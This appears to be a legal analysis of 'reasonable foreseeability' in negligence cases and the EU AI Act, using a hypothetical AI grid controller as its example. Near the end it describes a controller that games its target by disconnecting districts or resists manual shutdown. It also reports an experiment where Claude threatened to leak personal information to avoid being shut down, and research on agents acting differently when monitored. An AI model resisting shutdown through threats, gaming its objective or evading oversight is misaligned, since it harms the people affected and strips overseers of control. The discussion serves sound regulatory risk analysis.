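# Reasonable foreseeability in AI law and the treatment of speculative catastrophic risks

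## What "reasonably foreseeable" means in law, and four ways a risk can be speculative

Reasonable foreseeability is a legal standard that separates the harms a person or firm must take into account from those it may ignore. A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position ought to anticipate it, whether or not the actual person did. Judges developed the standard in the law of negligence, under which people who injure others through carelessness owe them compensation. Legislators have since written it into laws on product safety, the environment and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence, including the EU AI Act.

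The standard is easy to apply to most products. A ladder manufacturer, for example, knows that people fall off ladders. The standard is harder to apply to advanced AI models. Some researchers warn that a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control, and that either could cause mass death or injury, or damage on a comparable scale. No AI system has yet caused such a catastrophe, so a company that is legally required to manage foreseeable risks has to decide whether an unprecedented catastrophe is one of them. People who dismiss such risks as speculative would say that it isn't. Whether they are right in law depends on what they mean by "speculative" and on how courts and legislators define the standard.

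### The reasonable person

The reasonable person is an imaginary figure of ordinary prudence. The test is objective, so it does not help a defendant to prove that it did not think of the danger. In 1931 the American legal scholar Fowler Harper thought that the reasonable person's foresight came from general experience, including hunches and instincts, and not from the experience of particular individuals. Rane quotes Harper in *The Foreseeability Paradox* and sees a difficulty in applying this common sense to AI, because it is about how people behave and AI systems often fail in ways that people do not.

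Whether a harm meets the test depends on what has to be foreseen, who has to foresee it, and the date as of which foreseeability is judged. Together, these set the foreseeability threshold, the point at which the law requires someone to consider, prevent or pay for a possible harm.

### What has to be foreseen

One can describe any accident broadly or narrowly. The same event may be "damage to a wharf", "damage to a wharf by fire", or "a fire that starts when molten metal lands on cotton waste floating in oil", and each added detail makes it harder to foresee. Much litigation is about how specific the description should be. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same argument when autonomous AI agents injure people, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and developers calling the particular chain of events too remote or too novel.

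Courts settled the level of description piece by piece in the classic cases. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), the Court of Appeals of New York considered who has to be foreseeably in danger. A railway guard pushed a man who was struggling to board a moving train, and the man dropped a small parcel of fireworks wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked down some scales many feet away, which struck Helen Palsgraf. She lost. Chief Judge Cardozo wrote for the majority that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," and nothing about the parcel suggested a risk to someone standing where she stood. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten others' safety unreasonably, and that anyone in fact injured by a breach may sue if the act and the injury are closely enough linked. Cardozo's limit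 probably matters less for catastrophic risks, since a risk of mass casualties, if a developer can foresee it at all, is a risk to nearly everybody.

In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *Wagon Mound No. 1* after the ship involved, the Privy Council considered whether a defendant who could foresee one kind of damage was liable for another kind that it could not foresee. The ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Molten metal from a wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendant did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known, that furnace oil would burn on water. But the oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways, and that damage was foreseeable. Under *Polemis*, an English precedent from 1921, this minor damage would have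 been enough to make the defendant liable for the fire, because a careless party had to pay for every direct consequence of its carelessness. The Privy Council rejected *Polemis* and held that the defendant was liable for the fire damage only if damage by fire was itself foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a developer's ability to foresee that its model will sometimes give bad advice does not make an epidemic foreseeable.

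Defendants soon tried to extend this. In Edinburgh in November 1958, Post Office workmen went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, a flame shot up about 30 feet, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), still held the Post Office liable. Burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, and Lord Reid did not think it mattered that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way". The burns were worse than anyone would have predicted, but a defendant escapes liability only if the harm differs in kind, not just in extent, from what was foreseeable.

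That last rule matters for catastrophes, but it leaves open when a very large harm becomes a different kind of harm. Later cases show how much room courts have to decide this. In the Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), an asbestos cement cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted over a worker. Nobody had supposed that immersing the cover was unsafe, and the employer was not liable. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (House of Lords, 2000), a council had left a derelict boat on its land, and a boy was hurt trying to repair it. The Court of Appeal thought it foreseeable that small children would fall through the rotten wood, but not that older boys would try to repair the boat. The House of Lords described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and the boy won. In a passage included in e-lawresources' note *Jolley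 v Sutton*, Lord Steyn said that earlier cases do not definitively settle how precisely the manner or extent of an injury must be foreseeable, and that deciding this takes an "intense focus on the circumstances of each case".

Much therefore depends on whether an advanced AI model is more like the lamp or the cover. Developers know that their models sometimes do unexpected things, which suggests the lamp is the closer comparison. But the lamp was a known source of burns in particular, and saying only that a model is unpredictable does not identify a kind of harm.

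### By whom, and as of when

The reasonable person is taken to know what someone in the defendant's position would know. The law also treats a party as knowing whatever it should have found out, which is called constructive knowledge. In *Sharp v Powell*, an English case of 1872 that the Privy Council discussed with approval, the defendant's servant washed a van in the street and the water ran down the gutter towards a grating some 25 yards away. Ice had blocked the grating, so the water spread over the road and froze, and a horse slipped and broke its leg. The defendant was not liable because there was no evidence that he knew the grating was blocked. Chief Justice Bovill added that the answer would be different for someone who had "reasonable means of knowing" that an unusual consequence was likely.

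An AI developer can learn about a model's risks in a way hardly anyone else can, by testing it before release. Rane argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, so its foreseeability depends largely on the diligence of the model's creators, who at present have little incentive to look for it. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not running the tests. Counting constructive knowledge too removes much of that protection, but not all of it, because a plaintiff would still have to show what the missing tests would have revealed.

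Foreseeability depends on the date as much as on the person. Viscount Simonds wrote in *Wagon Mound No. 1* that "after the event even a fool is wise" and that only the foresight of the reasonable man can determine responsibility. The standard illustration is the Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). A hospital had followed common practice by storing glass ampoules of anaesthetic in a solution, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The contaminated anaesthetic paralysed a patient. The court held that the hospital was not liable, and Lord Denning, according to Tutor2u's case summary, warned against looking at a 1947 accident through 1954 spectacles. A hospital that kept storing ampoules this way once doctors knew about the cracks could hardly have relied on the same defence. Three years can change what experts know about an AI model's abilities, so a scenario may become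 reasonably foreseeable between one release and the next, or while a single model is in use.

### Small risks and cheap precautions

This leaves open how likely a harm has to be. On 9 August 1947, a batsman in Cheetham hit a ball over a fence whose top stood some 17 feet above the pitch, and it struck Miss Stone in the road just under 100 yards away. Lord Porter put the number of balls hit into the road at six in 38 years, and most such balls hit nobody. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords found for the cricket club. Its members knew that a ball might leave the ground and could conceive that it might hit someone, but Lord Porter said that this was not enough without "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". The decision still stands in England, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the High Court reaffirmed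 it in November 2020.

*Bolton* does not permit people to ignore every unlikely harm, as the Privy Council made clear in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, or *Wagon Mound No. 2* (decided in 1966, reported in 1967). This was its second case about the Sydney Harbour fire. The plaintiffs this time owned two ships that the fire had damaged, and the evidence differed from that in the first case. In the findings that Open Casebook reproduces, the trial judge thought that the officers of the *Wagon Mound*, had they considered the matter, would have regarded fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. He concluded that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable.

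The Privy Council disagreed and held the defendants liable. Lord Reid said that a reasonable man neglects a small risk only if he has a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The defendants had no such reason. According to the passage quoted in e-lawresources' note *The Wagon Mound No.2*, a vigilant ship's engineer would have noticed the discharge early, and stopping it would have cost nothing.

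In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (High Court of Australia, 1980), Justice Mason separated two questions that *Bolton* had treated as one. The first is whether a risk is foreseeable. It is if it is not "far-fetched or fanciful", and even an extremely unlikely event can meet that test. The second is what a reasonable person would do about the risk, which depends on the probability and severity of the harm, weighed against the expense and difficulty of preventing it and any conflicting responsibilities.

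On this approach, the size of a catastrophe counts in favour of precautions even when the catastrophe is unlikely. It does not follow that developers must take every precaution that would reduce the risk. Discharging oil into the harbour was an offence and lost the shipowner money, whereas releasing an AI model is generally lawful, profitable and useful to many people, so a developer has benefits to weigh against the risk. *Wagon Mound No. 2* bears most directly on safeguards that impose little burden.

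### Four meanings of "speculative"

Someone who calls a risk speculative may be making any of four complaints. This division is the report's own and does not bind courts, but the cases treat the four complaints quite differently.

1. The risk is *unprecedented*: the harm has never happened.
2. It is *unexplained*: specialists agree on no causal mechanism that would produce the harm.
3. It is *thinly evidenced*: there are few data, or competent people dispute what they show.
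4. It is *improbable*: specialists understand the mechanism and think that it will very rarely operate.

A risk can be speculative in several of these ways at once. For example, two critics might both say it is speculative that an AI system could escape its developer's control and do great damage. One may object that this has never happened, while the other grants that it could happen but puts the chance at one in a million. Their objections would need different replies.

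In negligence law, the fact that a harm has never happened before is a weak objection to liability. Past accidents are good evidence that a harm is foreseeable, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The cricket club was not liable even though balls had been hit out of its ground six times before, and the Post Office was liable for an explosion that no expert would have predicted.

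The lack of an agreed mechanism is more serious. In *Wagon Mound No. 1* and *Doughty*, the defendants won because the courts found they had no reason to think that oil would burn on water or that the cover would make hot liquid erupt. But the mechanism only has to be known in outline. Rane notes that after a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even the people who built the system are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. They can still foresee that the car may hit pedestrians.

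Thin or disputed evidence does not by itself make a risk unforeseeable, but it makes the result hard to predict. Courts decide on the evidence the parties present, and the two *Wagon Mound* appeals reached different results about the same oil spill. Evidence may also be thin because the party best able to collect it has not tried. The question then is what that party should have known, which the law calls constructive knowledge.

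Calling a risk speculative because it is improbable is a different objection. An improbable risk with a known mechanism is usually foreseeable, so the objection is about how much to spend on it.

### Duties before harm and liability after it

All of these cases began with an injury. The Privy Council said that there can be no liability in negligence until someone has suffered damage, and that the liability is for that damage and no other. This makes a court's task easier in one respect, because it knows which harm to ask about.

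Safety regulation and impact assessment require a developer to judge which harms are reasonably foreseeable before anything has gone wrong. The developer has to list the possible harms itself, choose how broadly to describe each one, and decide where to stop. Nobody can list every chain of events, so the duty is workable only if it concerns fairly broad kinds of harm.

The consequences of finding a harm foreseeable also differ. A court may order the defendant to pay for the harm, while a regulation may only require the developer to analyse or document the risk. A legislature can therefore reasonably ask developers to examine risks that are too uncertain to support a claim for damages. Rane proposes that regulators require tests and disclosure before a system reaches the public, and that courts later use the results to decide what its creators could have foreseen. For a catastrophe, the regulatory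 duty matters more, because damages do little for people who have died and the company may be unable to pay them.

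## The EU AI Act's risk management duty for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to look for foreseeable risks before selling the system and to keep looking afterwards. The provider is whoever develops the system and markets it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it falls under a product category or use that the Act lists, such as software that ranks job applicants or protects a power grid. The European Commission's website carries the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, including *Article 9*, the definitions in *Article 3* and the explanatory *Recital 65*.

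Nobody has had to comply with Article 9 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) records that the European Parliament adopted the amending law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. A private grid operator that installs a system in 2027 may therefore never benefit from Article 9, however foreseeable the system's faults are. Because of the delay, there are also no decisions to report, so any account of how Article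 9 works is an interpretation of its text.

### The four steps

Article 9 describes a continuous process with four steps. In the first, the provider identifies and analyses "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider cannot exclude a risk just because it is unprecedented, since "known" would already cover accidents that have happened and "reasonably foreseeable" would then add nothing. The word "reasonably" was a late addition. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred only to known and foreseeable risks, which gave providers less help in deciding when they could stop looking for risks.

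The second step is to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge when the system is used as intended and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The foreseeability test applies to the misuse, not the risk. For example, if a provider can foresee that operators will skip a safety check, it has to assess the risks that may result.

In the third step the provider evaluates "other risks possibly arising", using data it collects once the system is on the market. This step has no foreseeability test, so a risk that nobody foresaw can enter the process as soon as the data reveal it. It also changes the date of judgment, because Article 9 requires the provider to review its assessment regularly for as long as the system is in use, whereas the court in *Roe* asked what a hospital should have known in 1947. But monitoring relies on experience, so it will do little about a catastrophe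 that is not preceded by near misses.

The last step is to adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers (the organisations that use the system professionally) information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

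The legislature probably meant providers to act on the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them, but the drafting leaves a gap. The fourth step refers only to risks identified in the first, which concerns intended use, so on a literal reading a provider would not have to do anything about misuse risks after evaluating them. However, a later paragraph refers to reducing the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps, and under Recital 65, providers should take measures against foreseeable misuse. Recitals are not binding, but they help courts choose between possible readings, and it would be odd to make a firm study a danger that it was free to ignore. Under the same recital, providers should not have to give a system additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, though they are encouraged to consider it. A provider can often rely on warnings and built-in limits instead.

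Article 9 also requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance. This partly addresses the problem Rane identified, that developers have little incentive to look for harmful behaviour. But the tests serve to choose safety measures and to check that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 9 does not expressly require providers to search for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of.

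### What counts as a risk, and as misuse

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It sets no minimum probability, so a very unlikely catastrophe is still a risk. But the definition does not specify how to combine the two, and the method makes a large difference to how providers treat rare disasters. Suppose that one fault has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. A provider that multiplies probability by severity will treat them alike, because both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, while a provider that ranks hazards by severity will start with the second.

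Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that the Commission has offered no specific method for calculating risk. They argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, which would draw more attention to catastrophes. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers use their freedom to choose a method that makes their systems look safe. This would be easy to do for an event that has never happened, because its probability is mostly a matter of judgment.

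Article 3 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that could come about through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or because the system interacts with another one, whether or not that other system uses AI. The definition explains foreseeable misuse by referring to foreseeable behaviour, so it gives providers little guidance. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists the term among several core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in ways that raise as many questions as they answer.

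Recital 65 is more helpful because it asks providers to cover uses reasonably expected to result from "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system. That ties the inquiry to a product and its users, so a provider need not imagine everything a person could do with software. It may also set a higher bar for foreseeability. In *Wyong*, the Australian case, even an extremely unlikely event could be foreseeable, whereas "readily predictable" suggests something people commonly do. It is readily predictable that an engineer will silence a repetitive alarm. Sabotage of a power grid is less clearly so, although most people would call it foreseeable. However, "readily" does not appear in the binding definition, which should prevail if the recital conflicts with it.

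### Risks the provider cannot reduce

Article 9(3) limits the whole duty to risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or by giving adequate technical information. This limit applies however foreseeable the risk is. For example, a provider may be certain that storms will bring down power lines, but Article 9 does not require it to address that risk if no change to its software or manual would help.

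Under Article 9(3), a provider could argue that Article 9 does not apply to a catastrophic risk so poorly understood that nobody knows how to reduce it, which would leave the worst risks with the least attention. A narrower reading avoids this result by excluding only risks whose causes lie outside the product, so that a provider cannot use Article 9(3) to excuse a product that is dangerous in itself. This reading treats deciding what a system can do as part of its design, and a firm can nearly always reduce a risk by leaving out a function or limiting what the system controls. The word "reasonably" will still cause disputes, since a firm may reply that its customers are paying for the function it would have to leave out.

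### Teichmann's three principles

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, tries to give these open terms some content using the theory of risk regulation. Teichmann sees the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a danger before the science is complete, mainly in the Act's outright bans, such as the ban on social scoring. Proportionality explains why most AI systems face few duties or none. For the high-risk systems in between, Teichmann uses a test from safety engineering, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a firm keeps adding precautions until the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

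Parts of Article 9 fit an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard well. The article accepts that some risk will remain, and Article 9(3) covers risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate. The paragraph on residual risk fits less well, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", which depends on engineering rather than cost. In 2023 the Parliament proposed adding a reasonableness test to that paragraph, but the final text does not include one. The legislature also dropped the Commission's original requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible". It seems to have wanted a less strict standard without settling on ALARP or any other.

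The choice of standard matters most for a rare disaster that nobody knows how to prevent. Under ALARP alone, a firm that has taken every practicable precaution has done enough. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a risk can be as low as practicable and still be too high. Teichmann writes at one point that nobody should deploy a system if state-of-the-art measures cannot bring its risk down to an acceptable level. But later, discussing a very rare condition that could black out a grid, he suggests that the provider might defend the risk as acceptable until someone finds a solution. His first position is closer to the text of Article 9.

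Precaution plays a smaller role in Article 9 than in the rest of the Act. The legislature applied it when choosing which systems to ban and which to list as high-risk. A provider must then address the risks it can reasonably foresee. As in negligence law, this duty probably excludes dangers for which no specialist can describe a mechanism, but covers those for which the evidence is merely thin.

### Which systems are on the list

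The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and this limit excludes more catastrophic scenarios than the foreseeability test does. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The Commission may add a use if it poses a risk at least as great as those already listed. A model's ability to help a terrorist make a biological weapon does not make it high-risk, because making weapons is not a listed use. The Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

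Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would make it difficult for a provider to avoid this classification by describing its product vaguely. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted them.

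So foreseeability would help to decide which systems Article 9 covers, though not on its own, as well as which risks a provider must examine. In the same draft, the European Commission states that a system is not high-risk if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. Suppose that grid engineers regularly ask a general-purpose assistant which districts to disconnect. If the provider has clearly ruled out such use in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk and Article 9 does not apply, however foreseeable this misuse was. If the provider has advertised the assistant as suitable for any task, Article 9 probably does apply. The provider would then have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse of the assistant, which the wording of Article 9 does not limit to the listed areas. Such broad advertising could therefore bring some catastrophic misuse within a duty that would otherwise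 not cover it.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance firm Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

### An AI system that balances a power grid

In 2028, a company might sell a grid operator a system that monitors a country's generators and power lines. When supply and demand diverge, the system adjusts the generators' output. If that fails, it disconnects whole districts before equipment burns out.

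Teichmann assumes that an AI system for balancing load on a grid is high-risk. But under the draft guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald summarise them, such a system is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", it serves the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the state has designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software sold to an operator without that designation would not be high-risk. The Commission also interprets "safety component" narrowly, as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that balances the grid only to save money would not qualify. The system in this example does, because it cuts off districts to protect equipment.

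Other cases are harder to classify. In its draft examples, the European Commission treats as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown. It excludes a system that warns the control centre of impending outages so that staff can switch loads. It also excludes one that forecasts imbalances 15 minutes ahead, although it accepts that forecast errors could affect grid stability. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, whose definition of a safety component includes a component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A court might well take a broader view than the Commission.

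If the balancing system is high-risk, the provider has to decide which potential problems fall within Article 9. The table applies the tests to four of them.

| Scenario | Intended use or foreseeable misuse? | Reasonably foreseeable? | Can the provider reasonably reduce the risk? | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators rely on the system too much | Foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes, through design and warnings | Nothing |
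| The operator uses it outside its specification | Depends on the use | Yes for common shortcuts, no for eccentric uses | Usually | Eccentric uses, by foreseeability |
| A hostile attack | Intended use, with interference | Yes | Only for attacks on or through the AI system | Attacks elsewhere on the grid, by scope |
| The system pursues goals of its own | Intended use | Depends on how the firm built it | Partly | Extreme versions, by foreseeability or scope |

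Over-reliance is the clearest case of readily predictable human behaviour. The manual tells staff to check each recommended disconnection, but after six months without an error they approve everything in a second or two. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to this as "automation bias". The provider can make staff enter a reason before they approve, or show them how uncertain the system is. If people die in a blackout because nobody checked, the provider will not be able to say that the risk was outside Article 9.

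A provider should expect some use outside the system's specification. An operator may run the system above its recommended limits during a heatwave to avoid cutting off customers, or extend it to a neighbouring region with more solar power than the designers allowed for. The provider need not expect someone to use the system to run a hospital's oxygen supply, and that risk is excluded because it is not reasonably foreseeable. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. This would apply to an operator that buys a demand forecaster and wires it up to disconnect districts.

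*A hostile attack.* A hacker feeds the system false readings, and it disconnects a city. Hackers blacked out part of western Ukraine in December 2015, so an attack on a grid is foreseeable. It is less certain whether the attack counts as "misuse". Teichmann describes cyberattacks in one passage as reasonably foreseeable misuse by third parties, and in another as intentional misuse that goes beyond the foreseeable misuse of typical users. The provider's duty probably does not depend on the answer. The operator is using the system as intended while the hacker interferes, so the risk belongs in the first step, and Recital 65 includes risks from a system's interaction with its environment. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their performance. Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty. The provider can design software that rejects implausible readings,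 but it can do nothing about a hacker who gets into a substation by another route. That risk is just as foreseeable and may be just as deadly, but it falls outside the provider's duty because it lies outside the product. The operator has to deal with it under the EU's cybersecurity law.

The scenario that people most often call speculative is one in which the system pursues goals of its own, and it takes several forms. In a mild version, the provider has trained the system to keep the grid's frequency steady, and the system learns that it scores best by cutting off a district whose demand is hard to predict. Engineers know that software can meet a target in ways its designers did not intend. In a more serious version, the system interferes with attempts to switch it to manual control, because being switched off would lower its score.

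In both versions, the operator is using the system for its intended purpose, so these risks belong in the first step, and the provider must deal with them if they are reasonably foreseeable. The serious version is implausible for a conventional controller that can only output settings for generators, since nobody can explain how it would happen. It is speculative in that sense, so it is not reasonably foreseeable and the duty does not cover it.

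The answer changes if the firm has built its product as an AI agent, using a general-purpose model that can plan, read messages and operate other software. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment did not involve power grids, but it shows in outline how a system might resist being switched off, and negligence law requires a risk to be foreseeable only in outline. A provider that read about this result and then built such an agent into a grid would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Testing might not show whether the agent would resist shutdown, since Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research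 in which agents behaved differently when they expected to be monitored.

The provider can also reduce this risk by capping how many districts the system may disconnect, keeping the manual switch on separate hardware, and denying the agent access to email. Article 9(3) therefore keeps the risk within the provider's duty. It excludes the larger risk that the underlying model might escape from its developer and do damage elsewhere, because a company that sells grid software cannot prevent that by redesigning its own product. That risk concerns the model rather than the high-risk system, and the Act leaves it to the rules on general-purpose models.

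### Who decides

The provider, which profits from the system, makes all these judgments first, including which dangers are too far-fetched to consider. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. Under Recital 65, the provider should document and explain its choices and, when relevant, involve outside experts.

Technical standards should eventually narrow this discretion. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is a draft, so following it gives a provider no such presumption. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes the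 AI Act standards as a work in progress at risk of delay. The Act leaves much for them to specify. The paper divides its rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and finds that only a minority directly address sources of risk specific to AI, while most concern processes and documents. If a standard listed hazards for providers to examine, the list could in practice decide what is reasonably foreseeable, and omitting loss of control would make that risk easier to ignore. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

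For most of the uses in Annex III, such as grid systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. Independent inspectors, which the Act calls notified bodies, have a role in some biometric systems and in many products that already needed outside certification, such as medical devices.

National market surveillance authorities would provide most of the outside scrutiny of the grid system. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, they may re-examine a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk, order it to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Under Article 82, they may also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. They could use that power to address a danger that the provider had reasonably left out of its assessment, but only after noticing the danger. The Court of Justice of the European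 Union gives binding interpretations of the Act, but it cannot hear a dispute about how Article 9 applies to a grid system until the duty takes effect, in December 2027 at the earliest.

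## Systemic risk from general-purpose models: the EU definition and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. If such a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its provider must assess and reduce that risk, whether or not any customer uses the model for a purpose on the high-risk list. These duties cover dangers that Article 9 mostly leaves out, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

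These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. There is therefore some practice to examine as well as the legal text.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, quotes the definition in full and builds on it. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the many products and services that depend on the model.

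The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A harm that a much weaker model could cause just as easily is therefore not a systemic risk, however severe it is. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve. If a free model on an ordinary laptop can one day do what only the best models do today, the danger may be greater because more people will have access to those capabilities, but a provider could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models and therefore no longer systemic.

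The impact on the EU market can come from the models' reach alone, without anyone having to predict a particular harm. It can also come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition uses the foreseeability test only for these effects, and the test is easy to meet. As under Article 9, a risk is not excluded merely because it is unprecedented. The foreseeable harm can also be described very broadly. In *Hughes*, the boy won because burns were foreseeable. Under Article 3(65), it is enough that a provider can foresee harm to public health, without knowing which disease or attacker would cause it.

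Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" that may stem from developing, marketing or using the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and intrusion. Article 55 does not contain the words "reasonably foreseeable", which apply to it only through the definition of systemic risk. The word "possible" suggests that a provider should start with a wide search and rule risks out afterwards.

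These duties can begin before anyone foresees a harm. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, puts the number of models above the threshold at around 25. Unlike Article 9, Article 55 does not depend on a model's intended purpose, so a developer cannot avoid it by being careful about which uses it advertises.

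The explanatory *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, first lists actual or reasonably foreseeable effects involving major accidents, critical sectors, public health and democratic processes. It then lists risks identified by "international approaches", including weapons of mass destruction, "unintended issues of control", cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The recital does not repeat the foreseeability test for this second list. A provider that dismissed loss of control as fantasy would have to explain why the legislature included it.

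### How signatories identify and assess risks

The Code of Practice supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. Nine chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work on its safety and security chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while X has signed only the safety chapter and Meta has not signed. A firm that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. For signatories, following the Code is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance.

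Signatories identify risks partly by compiling an open-ended list of those that "could stem from the model and be systemic", under five headings that match the five interests in Article 3(65). They must take account of incidents and near misses involving their own and similar models, as well as relevant information from the AI Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and from the office's scientific panel. This makes it hard for a signatory to plead ignorance of a danger that the regulator has publicised. The signatory then analyses each risk on the list, considering for example how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and keeps those it finds to be systemic. Because "could" is weaker than "reasonably foreseeable", a strange scenario gets on the list easily, but it may well be removed when the signatory decides whether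 it meets the definition.

Four specified systemic risks bypass that filter:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear*: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain such weapons.
- *Loss of control*: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
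- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Every signatory must assess all four risks, even if its own staff think one of them is absurd. The chairs have in effect decided in advance that they are foreseeable enough to study.

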